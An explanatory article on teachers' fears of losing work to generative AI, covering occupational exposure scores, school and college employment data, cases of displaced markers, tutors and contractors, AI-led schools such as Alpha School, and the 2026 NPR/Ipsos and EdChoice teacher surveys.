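# Teachers' fears of losing their jobs to generative AI, in surveys and online discussions

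## What teachers mean when they say AI threatens their jobs

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that writes text or makes images on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, teachers have worried that they will lose their jobs to it. They include schoolteachers, who teach anywhere from preschool to the end of secondary school, and college teachers, who teach in higher education and range from tenured professors to staff on a contract for a single course.

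Teachers who say AI threatens their jobs may mean that it will reduce the number of teachers, that they expect to lose their own jobs, or that it is making teaching a worse job. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. For example, a teacher can believe that AI will shrink the profession but feel sure that her own job is safe.

### What AI can and cannot do of a teacher's work

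Generative AI now does some version of most of teachers' desk work, and a fair amount of their explaining. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some without. Students with AI most often asked it to explain concepts. They scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it on an unaided test immediately afterward, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the gain faded for students who had the AI write for them.

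*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with expert human tutors in one-hour sessions for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, with 2,383 students. Average gains differed by about 0.6 percentage points, which met the researchers' chosen test for equivalence, although the result for the verbal half alone was inconclusive. The cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents a session, against a market rate of $75 an hour for a person. Tutors could understandably find that alarming. But these were mostly students aged 18 to 23 who had agreed to take part, and tutoring them for an hour is very different from teaching a class of nine-year-olds for a year.

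There is less evidence on how well AI plans lessons and writes questions. Expert tutors in the same project ranked AI lesson plans only against each other, so the rankings don't show whether the best were better than a teacher's. Students disputed the answers to about 11% of the quantitative practice problems that one small model generated, though presumably the students were sometimes wrong. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn’t Optional in the Classroom* describes a study in which seven middle-school maths teachers used ChatGPT to adapt word problems to their pupils' interests and had to keep correcting its output.

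Studies of AI marking have produced conflicting results. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland sit at 16. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical marks. In English, the best model's agreement with the examiners was 0.75, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves. However, the English result rests on eight questions, and Fox, Samra and Jung work for Medly AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the answers. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 761 psychology assignments and found much less agreement. The highest scores were 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. All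 three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low. These results suggest that schools could hand over the marking of mock exams well before universities could do the same with degree essays.

Teaching also includes classroom work that a chatbot does not do, such as supervising children, breaking up fights and keeping a class quiet. A chatbot cannot take legal responsibility for pupils either. Schools and their staff owe pupils a duty of care, and software cannot hold a teaching licence.

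Pupils seem to need an adult even to start work. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator at Stanford, covers trials in two school districts where 40% to 47% of pupils left to work alone never opened the AI platform. Those who did averaged two to five minutes a week on it.

In a British trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by the LearnLM Team at Google and the tutoring company Eedi (2025), human tutors checked every message that an AI tutor drafted for pupils aged 13 to 15. They approved 76.4% of the drafts with a trivial edit or none. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace, because the AI kept asking probing questions after the pupil had run out of patience.

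### The separate fears

Job loss here means that a teaching post is cut, or not refilled, because AI does the work. One example is Third Space Learning, a British company that sells maths tutoring to schools. It used to employ students and graduates in India and Sri Lanka as tutors, but in 2025 it moved almost all of its tutoring to an AI called Skye. Its chief executive, Tom Hooper, described the tutors as "very understanding and supportive" in Schools Week's *The companies launching AI tutors to ‘transform the attainment gap’*, but would not say how many had lost part-time work. In a comment under the article, a reader who signed as Aruna, and who reported having taught more than 4,000 of the company's sessions, said there had been no meaningful consultation and no offer of retraining. The AI can cost schools less per child. A deputy head in Norfolk used to pay around £3,000 a year for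 about ten children, and now pays £5,000 to cover every child in the school.

Task loss means that part of a teacher's work, such as planning or marking, passes to AI while the post remains. For example, Mary Burns, who led a Brookings Institution report on students and AI, told Korbey for *AI wants to teach the class* (2026) that teachers who let a chatbot comment on pupils' work will have a smaller part in giving feedback. Few teachers would object to losing some other tasks, such as paperwork.

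Deskilling means that a job comes to need less skill or judgement, which can lower its pay and standing. The writer and teacher David Didau, whom Korbey quotes, separates planning a lesson from the intellectual preparation behind it, and warns that teachers who skip the preparation end up "performing lessons they don't fully understand". The risk depends on which tasks teachers hand over to AI. Using it to write letters to parents doesn't make them any less teachers, but if they let it decide what a lesson is for, they may after some years be unable to decide that themselves.

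A teacher could keep their job and skills and still end up with lower pay or a larger class. When the LearnLM Team asked its 17 supervising tutors to name the AI's most useful feature, 14 chose "supporting multiple students at the same time". The tutors meant this as praise, but a school short of money could conclude from it that one adult can now teach more children.

Loss of standing is the hardest of these fears to measure. Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, has no traditional teachers. AI handles all the academic instruction at its new Chicago campus, according to CBS News' *This teacherless school says AI can teach students in 2 hours*, and the adults are "guides". Many of the guides used to be teachers, and the principal, Joe Liemandt, told Korbey that they no longer need expertise in the subject. The chain had 22 locations in May 2026 and 46 schools by November. That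 month, Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?* reported fees of up to $75,000 and impressive results that nobody outside the company had verified. At those prices, most schools can't copy the model yet, but it shows teachers what demotion would look like. Zhai (2024), in *Transforming Teachers' Roles and Agencies in the Era of Generative AI*, suggests a milder change in ordinary classrooms, where teachers could lose some authority if students come to treat the AI as the authority. The paper is theoretical and has no measurements to support this.

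### Job insecurity

All of these fears are forms of what psychologists call job insecurity, a worker's own sense that he or she may lose the job or valued features of it. *Deconstructing Job Insecurity* (Urbanaviciute, Lazauskaite-Zabielske and De Witte, 2021) describes its two standard forms. Quantitative job insecurity is fear of losing the job itself. Qualitative job insecurity is fear of losing the features that make the job worth having, such as decent conditions or prospects. Teachers' fears of job loss are therefore quantitative, while their fears about tasks, skill, pay, class size and standing are qualitative.

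Urbanaviciute and colleagues point out that studies measuring both forms of job insecurity in the same workers consistently find more of the qualitative kind, the fear that a job will get worse. This makes sense because people who expect to lose a job usually expect to lose what is good about it too, while many others fear a worse job without fearing dismissal. A survey limited to whether AI will replace teachers could therefore miss much of what worries them. Job insecurity is also a perception, so it can be high where the risk is low, or the reverse.

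### Why the type of contract matters

Temporary work makes job insecurity more likely, and teachers' terms of employment vary widely. In American public schools, the district must show cause to dismiss a tenured teacher, who has passed a few years' probation, but it can still lay off staff when money or enrolment falls. AI seems more likely to affect these teachers' profession through vacancies that stay unfilled. George Greenbury, who helped create an AI tutor called Inkling, told Korbey that some schools use it as a full-time teacher when someone leaves and they struggle to find a replacement. This is the maker's own account, and it is hard to classify, because the AI filled a gap if no one applied for the post but took a job if the school stopped advertising because it had the AI.

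A college teacher on a contract for one course can lose the job without being dismissed. The contract ends with the term, and the college can decline to offer another without giving a reason. Roughly two-thirds of American college teachers work outside the tenure system, many of them part-time.

A language teacher may have a secure contract but teach a subject that is losing students. Students with a good translator on their phones may decide not to take French, and schools need fewer French teachers when fewer students enrol. This can happen even if AI teaches French badly, as long as it makes learning the language seem unnecessary.

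Private tutors sell the service that AI imitates best, usually with no promise of work beyond the next few sessions. But their jobs were already insecure. The owner of Varsity Tutors ended its service to schools the same day it notified them, according to NSSA's *Major Virtual Tutoring Provider Shuts Down; Experts Cite Lack of Evidence*, and another large provider, FEV Tutor, had closed abruptly in early 2025 as pandemic relief money ran out. Tutors who lose work therefore cannot always tell whether AI was a cause.

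Trainee teachers don't have jobs to lose yet, so their fear is about vacancies two or three years away and a career that might last forty. They also learn to plan lessons and mark work by doing a lot of both. If AI does this work, they could end up without skills that their older colleagues had the chance to acquire.

### Earlier predictions that machines would replace teachers

In the 1920s the American psychologist Sidney Pressey built a machine that set multiple-choice questions and scored the answers. He hoped for an industrial revolution in education, but found few buyers and gave up in the early 1930s. B. F. Skinner revived the idea in the 1950s with teaching machines that led a pupil through a subject in small steps. Skinner denied that they would replace teachers. He said they would save teachers labour, and expected each teacher to handle more students as a result. He saw this as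 a benefit, but larger classes are now one of the things teachers fear from AI.

Computer-assisted instruction came next. In 1966 Patrick Suppes of Stanford, who was running arithmetic drills for schoolchildren on a computer, predicted that within a few years millions of children would have a personal tutor as well informed as Aristotle. Most of them got drill and practice as a supplement to lessons. American public schools employed about 1.4 million teachers in 1960 and employ more than 3 million now, with far fewer pupils per teacher.

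In 2012, college teachers began to fear being replaced by massive open online courses, or MOOCs, which offered recorded lectures and automatic tests to anyone with an internet connection. Sebastian Thrun, who founded the MOOC company Udacity, suggested that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would be delivering higher education. In 2013 San José State University tried Udacity courses for credit and paused them within months because so many students failed. Its philosophy department refused to teach with a Harvard professor's online lectures, arguing that such courses would end up replacing professors. Most people who enrolled in MOOCs never finished them, and colleges continued to hire teachers.

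Teachers can take some comfort from this record, but not much. The old machines failed partly because they could not hold a conversation or read an essay, and machines can now do both. They also failed because most learners stop working when left alone with a machine, and the figures from NSSA suggest that this has not changed.

Teachers' present fear of losing their jobs to AI dates from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, though it existed earlier in a quieter form. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) quotes a 2019 review which warned that administrators facing budget cuts might be tempted to replace teaching with automated systems, and that staff might fear for their jobs. Pedersen also examined coverage of ChatGPT in *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist* up to May 2023. Of 55 articles that touched on education, 18 raised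 impending job loss, and one from *The Economist* named teachers, "especially those of languages, literature and history", as next in line after lawyers and financiers. The count shows what teachers were reading in the first six months, but it measures what journalists wrote, and some of these passages were about workers in general.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers have since studied the fear in several ways, each suited to a different question.

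| Evidence | The question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks | Which teaching jobs contain the most work that AI could do? |
| Employment records | Have teaching posts disappeared? |
| Opinion surveys | How many teachers hold a given worry? |
| Anxiety questionnaires | Which teachers are more anxious than others? |
| Interviews | What does a teacher mean by the worry? |
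| Studies of Reddit forums | What do teachers bring up when no researcher has asked? |
| Union contracts and laws | What protection have teachers won? |

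## How exposed teaching jobs are to AI, and whether any have been lost

Much of the talk about AI taking teachers' jobs goes back to a March 2023 paper by Felten, Raj and Seamans, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* It ranked roughly 800 American occupations by their exposure to AI that handles language, and 14 of the top 20 were teaching jobs. These scores don't predict job losses, and employment records so far show no sign that AI has eliminated classroom jobs in significant numbers. But some people in peripheral education jobs have lost paid work to AI, most of them on temporary contracts.

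### How an exposure score is built

Felten and colleagues built their index from the human abilities that jobs require. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists 52 abilities, such as oral expression, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, and rates how important and how prevalent each one is in every job. The researchers paid online survey respondents to judge how closely each of ten kinds of AI, from image recognition to translation, relates to each ability. The original 2021 index counted all ten kinds equally, but the 2023 version counted only language modelling, the technology behind ChatGPT.

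An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

$$\text{Exposure}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

Here *A* is how closely language modelling relates to ability *j*, and *L* and *I* are the prevalence and importance of that ability in occupation *k*. A job scores high when the abilities it relies on most are closely related to language modelling.

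As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two abilities, speaking, with a relatedness of 0.9, and lifting, with 0.1. A lecturer whose job has a weight (*L* times *I*) of 20 for speaking and 5 for lifting scores (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5) / 25, or 0.74. A preschool teacher with a weight of 20 for both scores 0.50. Speaking has the same weight in both jobs, so the preschool teacher scores lower only because the job involves more lifting, such as picking up children.

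The formula mostly measures how much of a job involves language, not whether ChatGPT can do the job's tasks. This produces some odd results. Law teachers rank 5th and lawyers 50th, while data entry keyers rank 343rd, although typing up documents is among the easiest office work to automate. The switch to language modelling changed the scores little, since the new ones correlate at 0.979 with the old ones.

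All 14 teaching occupations in the top 20 are in higher education, partly because the US government classifies college teachers by subject. English, history and philosophy teachers each take a place in the ranking, while nearly all secondary school teachers are counted as one occupation. Middle school teachers rank 97th, secondary teachers 114th, elementary teachers 181st, kindergarten teachers 255th and preschool teachers 319th. College teachers of practical subjects also rank far below the top 20, with nursing instructors at 232nd and vocational teachers at 304th.

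### How the ranking became news

*The Economist* reported the ranking within a month. Pedersen, who studied early press coverage of ChatGPT, cites its headline of 14 April 2023, "ChatGPT could replace telemarketers, teachers and traders". A later article in the magazine said that "Fourteen of the top 20 occupations most exposed to AI are teachers". All fourteen teach in colleges, which a schoolteacher could not have known from that sentence.

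The later *Economist* article was headlined "Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence" and said that only the bravest government would replace teachers with AI. Pedersen nevertheless describes the threat in this coverage as being that "AI teachers could replace all human teachers", which goes further than any of the passages she quotes. Felten and colleagues, who did not predict this, wrote that exposure could mean either substitution or help. They gave the example of telemarketers, whom a bot might replace or might supply with better lines during a call.

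In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) published a new measure of jobs' exposure to AI in *Labor market impacts of AI*, written for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. The next day, Angelo (2026) covered the paper for Fortune in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, under a headline that also called a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" "absolutely possible". Massenkoff and McCrory had used the "Great Recession" phrase for a hypothetical case in which unemployment in the most exposed quarter of jobs doubled from 3% to 6%. They wrote that their method should be able to detect such a rise.

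### Newer measures

Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, matched 200,000 Copilot conversations from the first nine months of 2024 to 332 work activities. An activity counts towards an occupation's score if it makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use. It counts for more if Copilot usually completes the task, if Copilot can handle a fair share of the activity, and if the activity matters to the job.

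The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, had 1,640 workers in Poland rate how far generative AI could automate tasks from their broad occupational group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs*). Experts reviewed a large sample of the ratings, and an AI model then used the results to score every task in the international classification of occupations. An occupation's score is the unweighted average of its task scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

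| Measure | What it captures | College teachers | Schoolteachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Reliance on abilities close to language modelling | 14 of the top 20 occupations | 97th (middle school) to 319th (preschool) |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Overlap with what people use Copilot for | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | How far AI could automate the job's tasks | 0.37 | 0.30 (secondary), 0.26 (primary), 0.21 (early childhood) |

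The numbers in different rows aren't comparable, but college teachers are more exposed than schoolteachers in all three, and schoolteachers with younger pupils are generally less exposed. The measures differ on how exposed college teachers are compared with other workers. They score fairly close to the top group, media and communication workers (0.38), in Microsoft's data, but far below data entry clerks (0.70) in the ILO's.

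The Microsoft score probably overstates the threat to teachers in one respect. Explaining things is among the activities that Copilot performs most often and most successfully, and every such conversation can count towards the score for teaching, even if the user only wanted to know how a mortgage works and would not have hired a teacher to explain it. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against reading the scores as forecasts. They cite bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines took over a core part of their work because banks could afford to open more branches.

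Using the ILO's labels, Gmyrek and colleagues class university teachers as having "minimal exposure" and schoolteachers as "not exposed". An occupation enters the lowest of their exposed bands when its average score plus one standard deviation, a measure of how much its tasks' scores vary, reaches 0.5. University teachers just miss that band, at 0.49. "Not exposed" means that few of schoolteachers' tasks come close to being automatable from start to finish, not that schoolteachers have no use for AI.

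Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that people already use Claude for at work. Tasks that Claude carries out alone get full weight, and tasks where it assists get half. Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75%. Massenkoff and McCrory use teachers as their example of a less exposed job, because AI can grade homework but can't manage a classroom.

Reasonable methods can give opposite answers about whether a teaching task is exposed to AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) re-estimated a widely used set of task ratings, and 535 tasks that had counted as directly exposed dropped to roughly zero. One of them, listed for special education teachers in elementary schools, was setting clear objectives for lessons and communicating them to pupils. Zero seems too low for this task because a chatbot can draft lesson objectives in seconds, though perhaps it can't communicate them to pupils.

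The averaging is a more serious problem. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations with the same average exposure can fare differently if one contains a bottleneck, a task that limits the rest of the work. If AI could do half of a translator's tasks and half of a teacher's, a translation agency might need half as many translators, but a school would still need someone in each classroom.

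The US Bureau of Labor Statistics summarizes this research in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last updated in August 2026. The categories combine five measures, including Felten and colleagues' 2021 index and those from Microsoft and Anthropic, and sort every occupation into one of four levels, from low to very high. The Bureau states that a category "is not a worker replacement estimate" and that the theoretical measures assume AI no better than what existed in mid-2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so these measures probably understate how much of a teacher's planning and marking AI can do, though they are less out of date about supervising children.

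### How much time AI saves teachers

How much of teachers' work AI already does is a more direct measure of the threat. Ipsos polled 545 American schoolteachers in April and May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). Of these, 62% had used AI in their work, and Ipsos asked those 339 users how much time it saved them each week. They answered in ranges, so calculating an average requires assuming a number of hours for each range.

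| Time saved per week | Share of users | Hours assumed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 hours | 8% | 6 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 5 hours | 14% | 4 | 0.56 |
| 1 to 2 hours | 34% | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Less than 1 hour | 29% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| None | 14% | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to about 1.7 hours a week per user. If the 62% of teachers who have used AI save that much and the rest save nothing, the average for all teachers is about one hour a week. American public schoolteachers reported working an average of 49 hours a week in a 2025 RAND survey, so one hour is about 2% of their week.

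This is a rough estimate. The top band has no upper limit, so six hours is a guess, but raising it to ten would increase the average for all teachers only to about an hour and a quarter. The bands also leave out anything between two and three hours. A bigger problem is that teachers have to compare their week with an imagined one without AI, and people may not be good at this. The question also covers only time saved, so it misses any work that AI adds, such as checking whether pupils wrote their own essays.

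In 2025, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation found a much higher figure of 5.9 hours saved a week among teachers who used AI at least weekly. Only about a third of teachers used it that often, so if the rest saved nothing, the average across all teachers was just under two hours.

If AI saves each teacher in a school of 50 an hour a week, the total is roughly one teacher's working week. The school still can't cut a post, because the saved time is spread across 50 people's evenings and free periods, and every class needs an adult during the day. The number of teachers a school needs depends on its timetable. A school that runs 1,200 lessons a week, with each teacher taking 24, would need 50 teachers even if AI did all of their planning.

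The danger for teachers is a change to the timetable. If the head decides that teachers who plan faster can take 25 lessons a week, the same school needs only 48 of them. Larger classes would have a similar effect by reducing the number of lessons to staff. One saved hour would not really cover the extra lesson, which also needs planning and marking, so teachers who kept their jobs would end up working more. For schoolteachers, job losses seem more likely to come about this way than through a chatbot teaching the class. An employer would also have to decide to make these changes, and a union contract can restrict that decision.

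### Employment in schools and colleges

School staffing in the United States has not fallen faster than pupil numbers, as it probably would have if AI were eliminating teachers' jobs. Public schools had about 50.8 million pupils in autumn 2019 and about 49.5 million in autumn 2023, according to the National Center for Education Statistics, and roughly 3.2 million teachers on both dates. Local public schools employed a little under 8 million people when ChatGPT came out and a little over 8 million in mid-2025, according to federal payroll figures, which also include staff such as bus drivers and classroom aides.

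The end of federal pandemic relief is an obvious cause of the cuts since then. Congress gave schools about $190 billion, many districts spent part of it on extra staff, and the deadline for committing the last of it passed in September 2024. A district that lays off teachers now, with fewer pupils and no relief money, would probably be doing so even if ChatGPT did not exist.

Teacher numbers in England have also changed little. The government's annual census counted about 468,300 full-time-equivalent teachers in state schools in November 2024, about 400 fewer than a year earlier. Primary schools lost teachers because births have fallen, while secondary and special schools gained them.

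Official US forecasts for education jobs are weak, but officials don't attribute this to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that jobs in education and libraries would grow by 0.6% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3.1% for all occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) attributes the slow growth largely to fewer children and falling school enrolment. An earlier projection had middle and high school teaching jobs shrinking by 1% by 2033, which the Department of Labor, as quoted by the careers publisher Vault, explained by pupil numbers, class sizes and state budgets.

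Bureau of Labor Statistics slides show that its staff used Felten and colleagues' scores to identify occupations that generative AI might affect. At the time, the jobs they expected AI to reduce were in business and office administration. In the newer projections, total employment grows by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). O\*NET's *Browse by Industry* lists college business teachers as growing faster than average. Felten and colleagues had ranked that occupation 22nd for exposure, so the government's forecasters evidently don't treat a high score as a reason to expect fewer teachers. The forecasters could be wrong, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that the Bureau's past forecasts added little to a simple continuation of existing trends.

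Job losses in schools could be hard to spot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 890,300 openings a year in education and library jobs, mostly because people leave permanently. That is roughly one job in twelve, so schools could shrink their staff quite quickly without dismissing anyone. But many schools already can't fill their posts. In 2025 the Learning Policy Institute, an American research group, estimated that about one teaching position in eight was either vacant or held by someone not fully certified for it. Where AI covers a vacancy, as Inkling reportedly does in some schools, it will be clear that AI has taken a job only if applicants return and the school doesn't hire them.

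Job losses in colleges are harder to attribute to AI, because the subjects most exposed to it were often in trouble already. West Virginia University voted in September 2023 to cut 143 faculty positions, and languages were among the subjects hit hardest. While planning the cuts, the university said it might replace some language teaching through a partnership with an online language app. But it also had a deficit of about $45 million, and enrolment in foreign-language courses at American colleges had fallen by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, according to the Modern Language Association. ChatGPT can't have caused that fall, because it was released a year later, although it could well make a recovery less likely.

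British universities have announced thousands of job cuts since 2024, mostly blaming tuition fees that haven't kept up with costs and a drop in students from abroad. Official figures take a while to show such changes, and those for 2023/24 recorded about 247,000 academic staff, some 3% more than the year before. American colleges face a shortage of eighteen-year-olds. Stacker's *Fastest-growing jobs in education* gives a projected fall in high school graduates from 3.86 million in 2025 to 3.37 million in 2041, or about 13%. Colleges will cut teaching posts as a result, and some will presumably use AI to cover the gaps, which will make it very difficult to tell which posts were lost to AI.

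The better evidence that AI affects hiring comes from outside teaching. Anthropic found that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in a highly exposed occupation, though the result was barely statistically significant. This might worry someone starting out as a lecturer in an exposed subject. It is less relevant to new schoolteachers, whose occupation is less exposed and has plenty of vacancies.

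### Paid education work that AI has taken

The clearest cases of displacement involve people who mark, write or tutor remotely. The largest is in Texas, which began using software in spring 2024 to score most written answers on its state tests, known as STAAR. The Texas Tribune reported that the state planned to hire fewer than 2,000 human scorers that year, down from about 6,000 in 2023, and expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. People would still rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those the software scored with low confidence.

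That is about 4,000 temporary jobs, but they were not teaching posts. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the loss, because Texas needed an unusually large number of scorers in 2023, when it redesigned the tests to include many more written questions. State officials also insisted that the scoring engine was different from generative AI such as ChatGPT. It learned from about 3,000 answers that people had already marked, and it can only score. The difference probably matters little to the scorers who were not hired again, but it affects whether their jobs count as lost to generative AI.

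Folha de S.Paulo reported in April 2024 that the education department of São Paulo state, in Brazil, planned to have ChatGPT produce digital lessons that specialist teachers had previously written. The teachers would stay in their posts to check and correct the AI's work, and a further team would review the result. The department said that AI would improve existing material and that people would remain responsible for it. The plan would still take a task away from these teachers and quite possibly deskill their work, since correcting a lesson takes less skill than writing one, unless the AI's mistakes are subtle. It would also affect far more teachers than the few who wrote the lessons, because classroom teachers have to teach from them.

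Language-learning companies have replaced some of their writers and translators. Duolingo ended the contracts of about 10% of its contractors at the end of 2023, and a spokesperson said AI was part of the reason. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told staff the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. He later said Duolingo had never laid off full-time employees. As with Third Space Learning's tutors in India and Sri Lanka, the people who lost work were not full employees of the company.

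Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, lost customers as students who had paid for worked answers found they could get similar ones free from ChatGPT. The company cut 22% of its staff in May 2025 and a further 45% that October, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google, which had begun to answer questions on its own search page. Chegg's staff were not schoolteachers, but private tutors and teachers at language schools could lose students in the same way, even if no employer decides to replace them with AI.

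None of this work required an adult in a room with children, and most of it came in small pieces, such as one essay, exercise or session, that a company could hand to software without reorganising anything else. Online college courses have some of these features, so the job of marking essays and answering students' emails, where a college already pays for it by the course, would be easier to automate than a primary school teacher's.

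### Schools with guides instead of teachers

A few schools have tried replacing class teachers with software while keeping an adult in the room. The best known is Alpha School, a private American chain that calls these adults "guides". Pupils spend about two hours a day learning academic subjects with adaptive software, and the rest of the day on workshops and projects with the guides. Alpha has advertised six-figure salaries for guides, well above what most American teachers earn, so it hasn't yet shown that AI makes schools cheaper to staff.

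In September 2024, David Game College, a private school in London, began a similar GCSE course with about 20 pupils, at £27,000 a year each. The pupils learned from AI platforms while "learning coaches" supervised. With several coaches, the course had more adults per child than an ordinary state school.

Unbound Academy matters more for most teachers because it is publicly funded. It is an online charter school, which means it is privately run, and its founders include people behind Alpha. Arizona's charter school board approved it by four votes to three in December 2024, for pupils in roughly fourth to eighth grade, with the same two hours of AI-led academic work a day. Pennsylvania rejected an application from the same group a month later, partly because it considered the model untested. Some American legislatures have since considered laws that would require a human instructor.

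An online school also weakens the argument that every class needs an adult in the room, since the pupils are at home and a parent may be supervising them. Unbound was new, so it had no teachers to dismiss. But state funding follows the pupil, so every child who moves there from a district school reduces that district's budget. If enough children moved, the district would have to cut posts, and it would record falling enrolment as the reason.

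## What national surveys of schoolteachers find

Most American schoolteachers do not expect AI to shrink their profession. In an Ipsos poll for NPR in April and May 2026, 20% agreed that "AI will eventually reduce the need for teachers in K-12 education", and 68% disagreed. Many more worried about AI's effect on their pupils. The published results of other large schoolteacher surveys cover AI extensively but include nothing comparable about teaching jobs, so this finding depends largely on one question. That question was about the profession as a whole, and doesn't show how many teachers expect to lose their own jobs.

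### The NPR/Ipsos poll

4% of the teachers agreed strongly and 16% agreed somewhat, while 21% disagreed somewhat and 47% disagreed strongly. Another 11% did not know. Ipsos asked the same teachers about six statements on AI in education, and the 47% was the largest share to agree or disagree strongly with any of them. The next largest was the 44% who agreed strongly that schools should teach pupils to use AI responsibly.

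The 545 teachers were a probability sample, drawn at random from a known population, so Ipsos can calculate the likely error. The margin of error is plus or minus 5.0 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, compared with 4.2 points for a simple random sample of the same size. The margin is wider because Ipsos counted some teachers' answers more heavily than others' to match the national profile for age, sex, race, region, education and income, and uneven weights make a result less stable. The design effect, which measures this loss of stability, was 1.40, so the 545 interviews give about the same precision as 389 from a simple random sample (545 divided by 1.40).

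The 5.0 points apply to a result of 50%, where the margin is widest. For any other share *p*, as a proportion, the formula is:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{545} \times 1.40}$$

With *p* at 0.20 this gives 0.040, or 4 points, so the true share of teachers who expect AI to reduce the need for them could be from about 16% to 24%. The share who agree strongly, 4% in the poll, could be as low as 2% or as high as 6%. Even 24% is a small minority, so the main result holds. The margin matters more for tracking the fear over time, because a repeat poll of the same size would have to find about 26% before anyone could be fairly sure that the fear had grown. The results that Ipsos gives from its 2023 poll of teachers do not include this question, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

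### Worries that more teachers share

Far more teachers agreed with the other statements about harm: 65% agreed that AI is hurting pupils' ability to form real-life relationships, 59% that it is eroding trust between pupils and teachers, and 57% that it is making it harder to assess what pupils know. In a separate question, 54% said that "AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking skills" described their views extremely or very well.

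Two of these complaints are partly about AI making the teacher's own job slightly worse, rather than replacing the teacher. Marking an essay is less useful when the teacher can't tell who wrote it, and the teacher may have to spend the time trying to find out instead. About 39% of teachers had started requiring more work by hand because of AI, and the same share required more of it in class. Michele Naber, a biology teacher in California whom NPR interviewed for Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), used to give extra credit to students who joined beach clean-ups and sent a photo as proof. She stopped after her son showed her how easily AI could fake the photo.

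When asked whether AI was making them better teachers, 32% agreed and 52% disagreed. Yet 84% were happy that they had become teachers, about the same as the 80% in 2023, so AI has not made teachers noticeably more likely to regret their choice of career.

Although 74% of teachers think AI has bigger implications for schools than computers or the internet did, few think it will reduce the need for teachers. The two beliefs are compatible, since computers and the internet changed schools without reducing the number of teachers, and a teacher could reasonably expect the same of AI.

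Teachers' own use of AI probably reinforces this view. Most had used it for work, but mainly outside lessons. Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* (2026) reports that 54% used it at least one day a week for planning or administration, compared with 23% during lessons. Among those who had used it, 69% had made quizzes or other materials with it and only 15% had used it to grade or comment on pupils' work. Teachers who use AI mainly to make worksheets see it as a tool for that task. That could be a sound judgement about what teaching involves, or it could just reflect how little of the technology most teachers have tried. Comparing users' and non-users' answers about jobs might help to show which is right, but Ipsos has not published them separately.

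Job security clearly matters to teachers, so AI could threaten something they value even if it put few posts at risk. In the poll, 87% agreed that they became teachers because they wanted a stable career, and 41% agreed strongly. These figures were up from 80% and 33% in 2023, a rise slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Ipsos also has a figure of 74% for 2018, but that poll used volunteers from the internet, so it isn't a fair comparison. The teachers were describing their past motives, and the question did not mention AI. The rise could mean that more security-minded people have entered teaching, or that teachers who see layoffs in other industries now remember caring more about stability than they did at the time.

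The figures on jobs have had little attention. Neither Ipsos' summary of the poll nor NPR's article includes them. None of the five teachers quoted in the article talks about losing a job, not even Josh Kauffman, who teaches English at an online public school in Alabama. He was bothered that his pupils were handing in more work written by AI and that he couldn't make them write in front of him.

### The EdChoice poll

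A second American poll from the same month asked about AI more generally. *Teachers and K–12 Education* (2026), by the school-choice advocacy group EdChoice and the polling company Morning Consult, surveyed 1,031 teachers online between 1 and 9 April. Asked how concerned they were about AI's future effects on society, 27% said they were extremely concerned and 24% very concerned, or 51% in total. The total was 41% among the general population and 35% among parents of schoolchildren, but those two groups answered about seven months earlier, in September 2025, and opinion may have changed since.

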